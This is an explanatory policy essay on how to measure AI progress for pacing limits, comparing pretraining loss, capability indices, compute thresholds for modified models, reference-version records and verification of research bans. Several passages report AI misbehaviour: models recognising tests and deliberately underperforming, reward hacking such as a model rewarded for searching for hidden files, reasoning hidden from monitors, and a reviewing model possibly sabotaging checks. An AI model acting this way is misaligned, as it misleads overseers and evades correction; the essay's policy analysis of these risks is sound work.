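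Anthropic's figures show why a limit on loss needs a common scale. In its own units and on its own data, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. If a treaty set a minimum loss of 0.70 without specifying units or data, Claude 1 would already have been below the limit when it was proposed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that people can compare the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their heights. Since their first published models, Anthropic's loss has fallen by 28% and OpenAI's by 26%, but these percentages don't show which company is ahead.

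Some of the mismatch comes from tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Under a fixed limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would appear much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees answered that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, as the example of models A and B shows. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint was that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

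The choice of test file is a harder problem than the tokenizer, because bits per byte doesn't correct for it. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised reporting perplexity on a single body of text, which hides differences between kinds of language, and their benchmark measures it on 546 separate domains. A company that trains heavily on code would do well on OpenAI's file, while a competitor whose model was better at biology or law would look less advanced than it was. A shared scale could average many domains, but developers would have to agree on how much each one counts.

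They would also have to keep the file secret. If the test text got into one company's training data, that company's model would predict the text unusually well, and the company would reach the limit without making a better model. OpenAI's internal code would also be awkward to use as a permanent standard, because few companies would want to give competitors their source code or let a competitor choose the test. An independent body could hold a new collection of text and run every developer's model on it.

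Companies may also have legal reasons not to publish their results. thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, might have to wait until its quiet period ended on 14 December, because investors could later challenge any choice behind the figures. Kaplan published the curve ten days before that date. Even so, a rule requiring only confidential reports to an independent body would avoid this problem. It would also avoid the loss of commercial secrets that OpenAI accepted when it published.

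### More capability at the same loss

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show what a developer adds after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it inadequate as the basis for a limit, and his best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table lists those models' losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The last column applies a hypothetical limit under which no model's loss may fall below 0.88.

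| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | With a floor of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Permitted |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Permitted |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Permitted |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The rule would block GPT-4.5 and permit o3, which scores 12 points higher. No other floor would fix this, because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and any floor that blocked o3 would also block GPT-4.5. A floor high enough to block o1 would also block GPT-4o, which scores 15 points lower.

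OpenAI changed more than the amount of reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3, so these were not controlled experiments. But Anthropic's models showed the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. GPT-5 also fits the pattern. It used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Transformer cites, and it came after a large pretrained model that many people found disappointing.

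Loss and capability index scores have remained only loosely related in 2026. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, and a better score, 177.4. 机器之心 also reports a METR analysis, which found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 without a similar acceleration in their index scores. A regulator therefore couldn't use past data to translate a limit on how far loss may fall into a limit on how much capability may rise.

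Pachocki would answer that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. On this view, GPT-4 already had the capacity for useful reasoning at a loss of 0.91, and the reasoning models only developed it, so a limit on loss would still restrict the supply of new abilities. That may be right about where abilities come from, but a limit on loss alone would still be insufficient. A latent ability becomes dangerous when someone can use it, and OpenAI took about two years to draw out much of the ability that GPT-4-level pretraining had created. In Kaplan's terms, loss gives a lower bound on capability but not the upper bound that a ceiling needs.

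Pachocki's actual wording, "perplexity and other measurements", leaves room to fix this, but the fix would depend largely on the other measurements, which he has not specified. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that developers could do unlimited post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that a limit only on pretraining is "fundamentally insufficient" and would prefer to stop all training until developers agree on rules.

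### Making a model look worse than it is

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. Developers normally want their models to look as good as possible, but under a floor on loss they would have reason to make them look worse. Kaplan thinks this would be easy, and 机器之心 lists several of his examples:

- Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change this schedule and let later training make up the difference.
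- They could train partly for a different goal, such as text diffusion, in which a model gradually restores text that has been corrupted. The model might be just as useful but worse at predicting the next token.
- They could leave the test data in a format that the model had rarely seen.

None of these would necessarily weaken the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so raising it would cost a company almost nothing. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or falsify its results, which auditors would be more likely to discover.

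The necessary change can be tiny. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would score 0.71, and so stay above a minimum of 0.70, if it gave each correct token a probability of about 49% instead of 50%. Stein-Perlman also thinks that a developer could increase perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about.

Davidmanheim disagrees in part. He considers a pretrained model's perplexity harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, though he accepts that a developer could easily sabotage its result on a particular dataset. The disagreement is partly about whether a developer wants its model to look better or worse. Loss is a trustworthy record of progress when a company wants to impress people, because a low loss on text the model has never seen is hard to fake. But a company near a limit would want a high loss, which is easy to fake.

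It would help if the independent body kept its test text secret, used several formats, and required each developer to finish pretraining with the same schedule of shrinking adjustments before the measurement. It could also count the lowest loss at any checkpoint, including those from later stages. This would address another of Kaplan's concerns, that a developer could move ordinary next-token prediction into its reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. A model with a different kind of training goal still couldn't be compared fairly. Each precaution also makes the scale more intrusive and less like the single published number that made it attractive.

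### Whether a limit on pretraining would make models less safe

Kaplan's most serious objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would have reason to take smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he argues that a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue scores at the expense of what its developers want. OpenAI's July incident makes this plausible, since training had rewarded the model for searching for hidden files.

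Kaplan disclosed results from an automated audit of four Claude models to show that stronger pretraining can make models safer. The four models went through post-training in the same period, and a lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. The comparison is further limited because it varies the size of the base model, while his argument is about adding much more reinforcement learning to a small one. A better test would compare the behaviour of two models with equal capability index scores, one with a stronger base and the other with more reinforcement learning.

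OpenAI has contrary evidence that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control over its chain of thought than earlier Claude models. He replies that developers can also use the same improved pretraining to build stronger monitors. Stronger monitors would help with specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, but would help less if they depended on reasoning that the model no longer wrote down.

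So it isn't clear whether pretraining or reinforcement learning is the more dangerous source of new capability. But Kaplan's argument requires only that a limit on one would push developers towards the other, and the history of o1 and o3 supports this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that laboratories could also use the time during a limit on pretraining to find better ways to train. Stein-Perlman raises the same problem of overhang.

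### How a capability index works

A capability index avoids the gap between pretraining and the finished model, because it uses the results of tests on finished models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests through item response theory, a statistical method that places the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests on one scale. In its usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

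Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results.

Suppose that *a* is 0.1, an easy test has a difficulty of 120, and a hard test has a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 95% and 50%. The hard test distinguishes the two models more clearly because their scores differ by 23 points on it, compared with 7 on the easy test.

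Models do not all have to take the same tests to be compared. If GPT-4 took an old test and a medium-difficulty one, and a new model took the medium-difficulty one and a hard one, the test they share connects their scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this as stitching tests together on a common difficulty scale. Researchers can then retire tests that have become too easy and still compare new models with older ones, as long as enough models take both old and new tests.

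### How a capability index fails

An index needs a steady supply of harder tests because models soon score near the top on existing ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, is a typical example. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when researchers published the exam in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If a law fixed the tests in its index, the strongest models would eventually all score near the top. An agency could keep adding tests, but its choices would affect which models crossed the limit, just as Chinese models fell further behind when Artificial Analysis changed its index.

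The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's public index gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.2, with a range from 153.7 to 163.8. If the ceiling were 155, the best estimate would put GPT-5.4 over it, but the company could reasonably argue that the model might be under it. The range extends three times as far above the score as below it, so the greatest uncertainty is about how strong the model might be, which is what a regulator enforcing a ceiling most needs to know. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have central scores 2.5 points apart, and their ranges overlap by more than six points. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether to use the central estimate or the upper end of the range.

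Anthropic's index is separate from the public one. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets of tests, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Kaplan's comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 therefore relies on a scale that OpenAI cannot reproduce. A different set of tests would be unlikely to reverse the result, but a company facing a ban would be entitled to see the test questions.

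Scores also depend on test conditions. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only in their public ones, so the three-point difference may be due as much to the set-up as to the models. A common rule would have to specify how long each model may think, which tools it has, and how many attempts it gets.

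An average can also hide the changes a regulator most wants to know about. A model might improve sharply at hacking and get slightly worse at other things, leaving its index score unchanged. Unlike loss, an index score is also only available late in training, after reinforcement learning. A developer could test checkpoints earlier, but it would have to do some post-training first.

If models can recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them, a capability index is unreliable, and no change to its formula would fix that. Pretraining loss is less exposed to this problem because it is usually calculated from the probabilities the model gives to ordinary text.

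### Combining several measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures for what it misses: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans still are. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models, and developers would wait before using a new frontier model for research. Lorica would pay at least as much attention to the share of development work done by AI, and to progress in monitoring, as to the usual performance measures.

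These measures fail in different ways, which is the main reason to combine them. If a developer replaces pretraining with reinforcement learning, the model's capabilities will still show up on the capability index. A model that deliberately does badly on the index may still have a suspiciously low loss. Tests of whether a model can evade monitors address the danger more directly than either, because a very capable model is less worrying if its developer can reliably see what it is doing.

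A combined rule has to state what happens when the measures disagree. Suppose a law sets a floor of 0.88 on loss and a ceiling of 145 on Anthropic's index. If crossing either limit breaks the rule, the law stops GPT-4.5 and o3 but permits GPT-4o and o1. If a model has to cross both limits to break the rule, the law permits all four. The stricter version would be much harder to evade, but it would sometimes stop a model like GPT-4.5, which had a strong base and modest abilities. A developer whose model was stopped could reasonably be allowed to continue if it showed that its safeguards were adequate, as OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested for their own limits.

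The research measure is the least standardised. Anthropic's figure for the share of research led by Claude and OpenAI's count of agent workdays measure different things and can't be converted into each other. A company could also change its figure by reorganising who supervises which task. At present, such figures are more useful for spotting a rapid change within one company than for deciding which of two companies has gone too far.

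The same is true of loss, at least for now. thezvi argues it is fine if developers' numbers are not comparable at first, because the change in loss between models in the same family matters most. Ajeya Cotra of METR has also called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. OpenAI's loss fell by 3.8% between GPT-6.2 Astra and its unreleased November model, and Anthropic's fell by 5.1% between Fable 5.2 and its own unreleased November model. Regulators could not assume that the same percentage fall meant the same gain in capability at both companies, since each company's test file has its own unknown minimum loss. But they could ask each company to explain an unusually large fall before it continued, provided the company had kept the earlier model, test file and measurement method unchanged.

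## Recording a reference version and deciding which changes count

A company that keeps an earlier model still needs a rule for deciding when a later version differs enough to matter. Developers change their models constantly, and no regulator could review every change. Laws on medical devices, recruitment software and general-purpose AI already set this threshold in different ways. All of them depend on a comparison with some earlier version, whether or not they specify which one.

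### Changes to a system that has passed an assessment

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

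The reference version is the system as assessed, plus any changes the provider planned at the time. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. Retraining the software every year on the latest applications is a harder case, as is a vendor update that replaces the underlying AI model with a newer one. Whether these changes count depends partly on how broadly the provider described its plans at the start, which gives providers an incentive to describe them broadly.

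Nobody has yet had to apply this test. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves planned changes to medical devices. Since Congress amended the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. FDA guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other change follows the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

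Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as the software still finds at least 92% (an invented figure) of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version finds 93%, the company can release it. The company could not use the plan to add tumour detection, however well that worked, because the FDA never approved that change.

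US law also prevents approved changes from becoming a new starting point. Manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has since changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved.

An AI developer could file a similar plan before a training run. Olmo's developers, for example, could have proposed another 21 days of the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with tests every few days and a score at which they would stop. Reviewers could then compare what the developer did with the plan.

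Predicting the result would be much harder. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. A stroke detector also has one purpose and an obvious test, while a general-purpose model might improve at something nobody thought to measure. A plan for AI training should therefore specify the method, the tests and the stopping points rather than rely on a forecast of the model's abilities.

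### The EU's one-third rule

CERRE points out that the test for high-risk systems does not work the same way for general-purpose models, because they have no conformity assessment that defines their purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute instead. Under the final wording, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

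This is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so individual cases can turn out differently. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under an earlier draft, a developer's own changes could have created a new model, but the final text rules this out, according to *EU Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that developers distil, compress and merge models in ways that make it difficult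 to say where one model ends and another begins.

This makes the rule unsuitable for measuring one developer's progress. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests they share a pretraining run. If they do, they count as a single model under the guidelines, even though o3 is much more capable. OpenAI would still have to keep its risk assessment and documentation up to date as the model changed. But the one-third rule is meant to decide which company is responsible for a model. Copying it into a law on pacing would exempt the changes the law was meant to control.

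The figures behind the rule are also rough. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If the estimates for the original model and the modification were both off by that much in opposite directions, a modification reported as using one third of the original's compute could have used anywhere from 18% to 62%. Developers have to count the compute they use to produce private synthetic data, including examples they throw away, but not compute for exploratory research, safety tests or training a "teacher" model for distillation.

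A company that modifies a model often cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, and the original poses systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knew this could use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, while a company that could neither find nor estimate the figure could use only about a third as much. A public record of each model's training compute would remove this difference.

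### California and New York

SB 1047, California's vetoed first attempt at regulating large models, had a fixed limit. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. That is 30% of the original compute for a model at the 10^26 threshold, close to the EU's one third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

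The bill also had a gap, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes. The bill apparently ignored fine-tuning if the original model was below the threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law despite using 1.4 × 10^26 in total.

The law that California did pass, SB 53, closes this gap by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law does not define "substantially modified" or specify which version to compare with. Developers must therefore judge for themselves whether an update is large enough to report, and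 may choose whichever earlier version makes the change look small. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for an amount of fine-tuning that regulators could safely ignore. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining and is extremely common. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face platform listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They set the threshold at the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably distinguish from chance.

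Their data came from a 2022 DeepMind paper on a model called Chinchilla, which measured how loss falls as developers use more compute. Loss in that data varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so a fall of about 2% would show a real improvement with 95% confidence. They assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives

compute needed for a 2% fall = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

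A developer would thus need 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos rounded up to 15%. They proposed that fine-tuning should count towards a legal compute threshold once it passes 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning with 1.4 × 10^25 would count, and the total would exceed 10^26. Fine-tuning with 1.3 × 10^25 would not count, so the model's official total would stay at 9 × 10^25.

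The calculation has several weaknesses. It describes additional pretraining of the usual kind, and Pistillo and Villalobos did not fine-tune any models to check it. A 2% fall in loss does not mean a 2% gain in what a model can do. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If the power were −0.10, the same 2% fall would take 22% more compute. If researchers could reliably detect a 1% fall, the threshold would drop to 7%.

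So the 15% figure depends on how precisely researchers can measure loss, and is a poor guide to how much change is dangerous. It is useful mainly for comparison. By the same formula, the EU's one-third figure corresponds to a 4.2% fall in loss, about twice the smallest change that Pistillo and Villalobos thought detectable.

### Whether compute reflects the size of a change

Compute is a good guide when a developer does more of the same training, but a poor one when the method changes. The table compares the Chinchilla calculation with the result for Olmo and three examples of later training. UL2R, which Pistillo and Villalobos mention as an exception to their argument, trains a finished model a little further on a different mixture of prediction tasks. Bloomz, Flan and Minerva also come from their paper as examples. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite the 2023 review in *On Regulating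 Downstream AI Developers*.

| Change | Extra compute, relative to the original training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 | About 0.3% | 8 to 13 points higher on tests of following instructions |
| UL2R | 0.1 to 1% | Much better results on later tasks |
| Methods in the 2023 review | Usually under 1% for fine-tuning | Most matched more than five times the original training compute |
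| Fine-tuning behind Bloomz, Flan and Minerva | Under 10% | Large gains in some narrow areas |
| More pretraining, by the Chinchilla formula | 14.4% | Loss about 2% lower |

These effects are not all comparable, and researchers usually test a method on the tasks it is meant to improve. Pistillo and Villalobos think that fine-tuning rarely adds much general ability and mostly adjusts what is already there. Even so, all five changes, including those that brought large improvements, would fall below both the 15% and one-third thresholds. A change can also use no training compute. CERRE points out that external tools, new scaffolding or revised instructions can unlock new capabilities.

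Lowering the threshold to 1% would not solve this, because a regulator would have to deal with many harmless adaptations and would still miss some important changes. A better approach is to treat a large amount of compute as a sufficient reason for a review, but not the only one. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a test of this kind, which combines a compute threshold with a check for new or greater risks. For a frontier developer, other reasons could include a new training method, access to new tools, the removal of a safeguard, or an unusual jump in test scores.

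Reviewers could also compare the behaviour of the two versions directly, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider more thorough. This takes more work than counting FLOP, and somebody still has to decide how much difference is too much. The researchers propose experiments to test how well compute and other simple measures predict changes in behaviour, but they set no threshold because they consider that a matter of law and policy.

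### Companies that modify other companies' models

Compute thresholds are particularly weak at catching changes that make a model less safe, because such changes can take far less than a third of the original compute. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, report that developers can cheaply undo a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

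Williams and colleagues call companies and individuals that modify other people's models "downstream developers". Directly regulating all of them would be impractical. The number of organisations using just one Microsoft service that permits such changes grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Downstream developers range from multinational companies to individual hobbyists, and many know little about how the original developer trained the model.

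Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make the original developers responsible for some of the risk, for example by limiting which modifications customers can make. They would add direct duties only for downstream developers who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Limits on modifications can work when customers fine-tune a model on its developer's servers, but they are much weaker once the developer has published the weights, because anyone can then change the model on their own computers.

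If the original developer keeps the unmodified version, investigators can use it to decide who is at fault. Hacker and Holweg suggest giving both versions the same prompts. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the modification is the likely cause. This works well for a specific error, such as a false accusation that a model learned from a customer's data. It is less fair when the original model's safeguards were so fragile that ordinary fine-tuning removed them, because the original would still pass the test.

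### How small changes add up

A developer can avoid any threshold by dividing a large change into small ones, unless the rule counts them together. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then modifies it four times, using 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP each time. The limit is one third of the original compute, or 10^25 FLOP, so no single modification exceeds it. The table compares two ways of measuring the modifications.

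| Modification | Running total (FLOP) | Running total, relative to the original model | This step alone, relative to the version just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 53% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 80% | 17% |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 107% | 15% |

With a fixed reference version, the running total passes one third at the second modification. If the company updates the reference version after every step, no modification passes one third. Each modification is also a smaller share of its reference version than the last, because more compute has gone into each new reference version. By the end, the company has put more than twice the original compute into the model without triggering a review.

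A stricter threshold only partly helps. At 15%, the first three steps would each trigger a review even with an updated reference version, but the fourth, at 14.8%, would not. If the limit were one third and the reference version were updated at every step, a developer could multiply a model's total compute almost tenfold in eight steps without triggering a review.

The Commission's guidelines do not specify whether to add up successive modifications, or which model is the "original" when one company modifies a model that another has already modified. The proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos counts fine-tuning in aggregate, which is an advantage over the EU rule regardless of whether the 15% figure is right.

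With a permanently fixed reference version, by contrast, every change after the second modification in the example would exceed the limit, including minor corrections. One solution is to keep the reference version fixed until a full review, then replace it with the version reviewers examined. In the example, the first review would follow the second modification, when the model's total compute was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The new limit would be a third of that, about 1.53 × 10^25 FLOP. The third and fourth modifications add up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the fourth would trigger another review.

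CERRE suggests a looser version for high-risk systems, in which authorities would periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would burden companies less than keeping a running total, though CERRE warns that it would still add to their burden. But a scheduled check might come months after the important change. For frontier models, a running total is safer because it triggers a review as soon as the limit is passed.

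Resetting the reference version after each review would not by itself slow a developer that kept passing. A pacing rule would also need a time limit. It could, for instance, compare every model released or used in a given year with the version the developer had on 1 January. The comparison should apply whether or not the new model was built from the old one. A rule that counted only modifications would miss the largest advances, because a developer that starts a fresh pretraining run has no original model to modify. The natural reference version for a new model is the most capable one the same developer had at the last review.

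### What a usable record contains

EU law already requires some records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model covers its architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Providers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. But it can serve as a reference version only if the provider also keeps the old editions, and even then nobody can run an earlier model from a description of it. The table lists what a fuller record would need.

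| Part of the record | What to keep | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies from the end of each training stage and from each review | How the old model performs on tests invented later |
| Code and settings | Training code, scoring software and the schedule of adjustments | Whether the method changed, for example by exposing written reasoning to scoring |
| Data | Training text, examples and practice environments, or precise identifiers for them | Whether new abilities came from new material |
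| Ancestry | Teacher models and any models merged into this one | Whether the developer copied abilities from another model |
| Compute | A running log for every stage and modification | Whether small steps have added up |
| Test results | Questions, full answers, time limits and tools allowed | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Surrounding software | Instructions, tools, scaffolding and safeguards | Whether the change came from outside the weights |

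The weights are the most important part of the record, because reviewers can repeat tests on them but cannot reconstruct them from the other records without repeating the training. But the weights alone are not enough to explain why a model changed, as Google's misplaced penalty showed. To continue training from a saved copy, a developer also needs the running averages that most training software keeps for every weight.

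Storage is not a serious obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a copy of Olmo's 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion weights would need only about two terabytes. Training data and full test transcripts can take up much more, so a rule might let companies keep only identifiers for public data that others already store.

### Who should keep it

The developer is the obvious choice to store the weights, since it already has to protect them from theft. But a developer under investigation would have reason to delete a version that could be used against it, or to replace it with another. Giving full copies to a regulator would prevent this, but it would also create another target for thieves, who could use stolen weights without any of the developer's safeguards.

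A compromise is for the company to store the files while an independent body holds a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The body could detect any change to a file because the hash would no longer match, but it could not reconstruct the weights from the hash. This would not stop a company from deleting a version, so the law would need to require companies to keep the files for a set period. The hash also would not prove that the company had recorded the right model. Embedded evaluators could check that by watching the company save the file and running a few tests on it.

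Less sensitive information could be shared more widely. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. If it listed each version's date, parent model and training compute, companies that modify a model would know which threshold applied to them, and regulators could add up changes made by different companies.

Outsiders should also decide when a company records its reference version. A company that knows its future allowance depends on this year's model would want to record the strongest version it has, even one built quickly for the purpose, because later models would then look like smaller advances. A law could reduce this incentive by setting a past date, provided the company still has the files, or by using the last version that outside testers examined before anyone proposed the rule.

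## Checking what was done during training

A developer can get its training record wrong by accident, as OpenAI did when it scored its models' written reasoning during training without noticing. A developer that deliberately hid a forbidden method would be harder to catch. Outsiders' chances of detecting the method depend mainly on how much computing power it needs and how much of the company they can see.

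### Which restrictions are easiest to verify

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty containing such a ban, but he leaves open which research to forbid. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue the research out of conviction.

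A ban on small experiments would be very hard to verify. Scher cites a 2025 study of the algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. That is about 10^21 FLOP in total, a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain Olmo 3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

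Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large training runs, and several of the most important ones bring different gains in large runs than in small ones. A secret project would need far more chips to learn which of its ideas were worth using. A rule against using a new method in a large training run is therefore much easier to verify than a rule against discovering it.

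Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that if governments criminalized the research, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Both points would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. A hidden group could then copy a capable model and run it on its own chips, leaving inspectors with few people to watch or question. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

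### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher sorts his mechanisms by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering, interviews, inspections | Most need little new technology, but lie detection is unreliable |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, signed statements from staff | Varies: signed statements could start at once, while code review needs safeguards against cheating |
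| Known AI chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what models are used for | Mostly needs substantial research first |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data | Can begin now, but is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Scher puts automated code review first for known developers. An AI system would read all of a company's research and production code and report only possible violations, such as a file that implements a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would not need to see the rest, so the company would reveal few secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure that the company had submitted all the right code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. The model might also try to sabotage the check.

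Scher also sees particular value in reviewing training on large, monitored clusters. A secret project might discover an algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a much bigger cluster. Reviewers would check that every algorithm in the larger run was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They would need a dated list of known methods. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so each would have to disclose its existing ones confidentially when the rule took effect, or reviewers might later mistake them for new inventions.

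Another mechanism is to test finished models for unexplained gains in capability. If a treaty had frozen both compute and research, a clear improvement over earlier models would suggest that somebody was breaking it. Such tests reveal little about the company's methods, and they work only if earlier results are available for comparison. Scher treats a gain only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot reliably predict how changes in training affect capability, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

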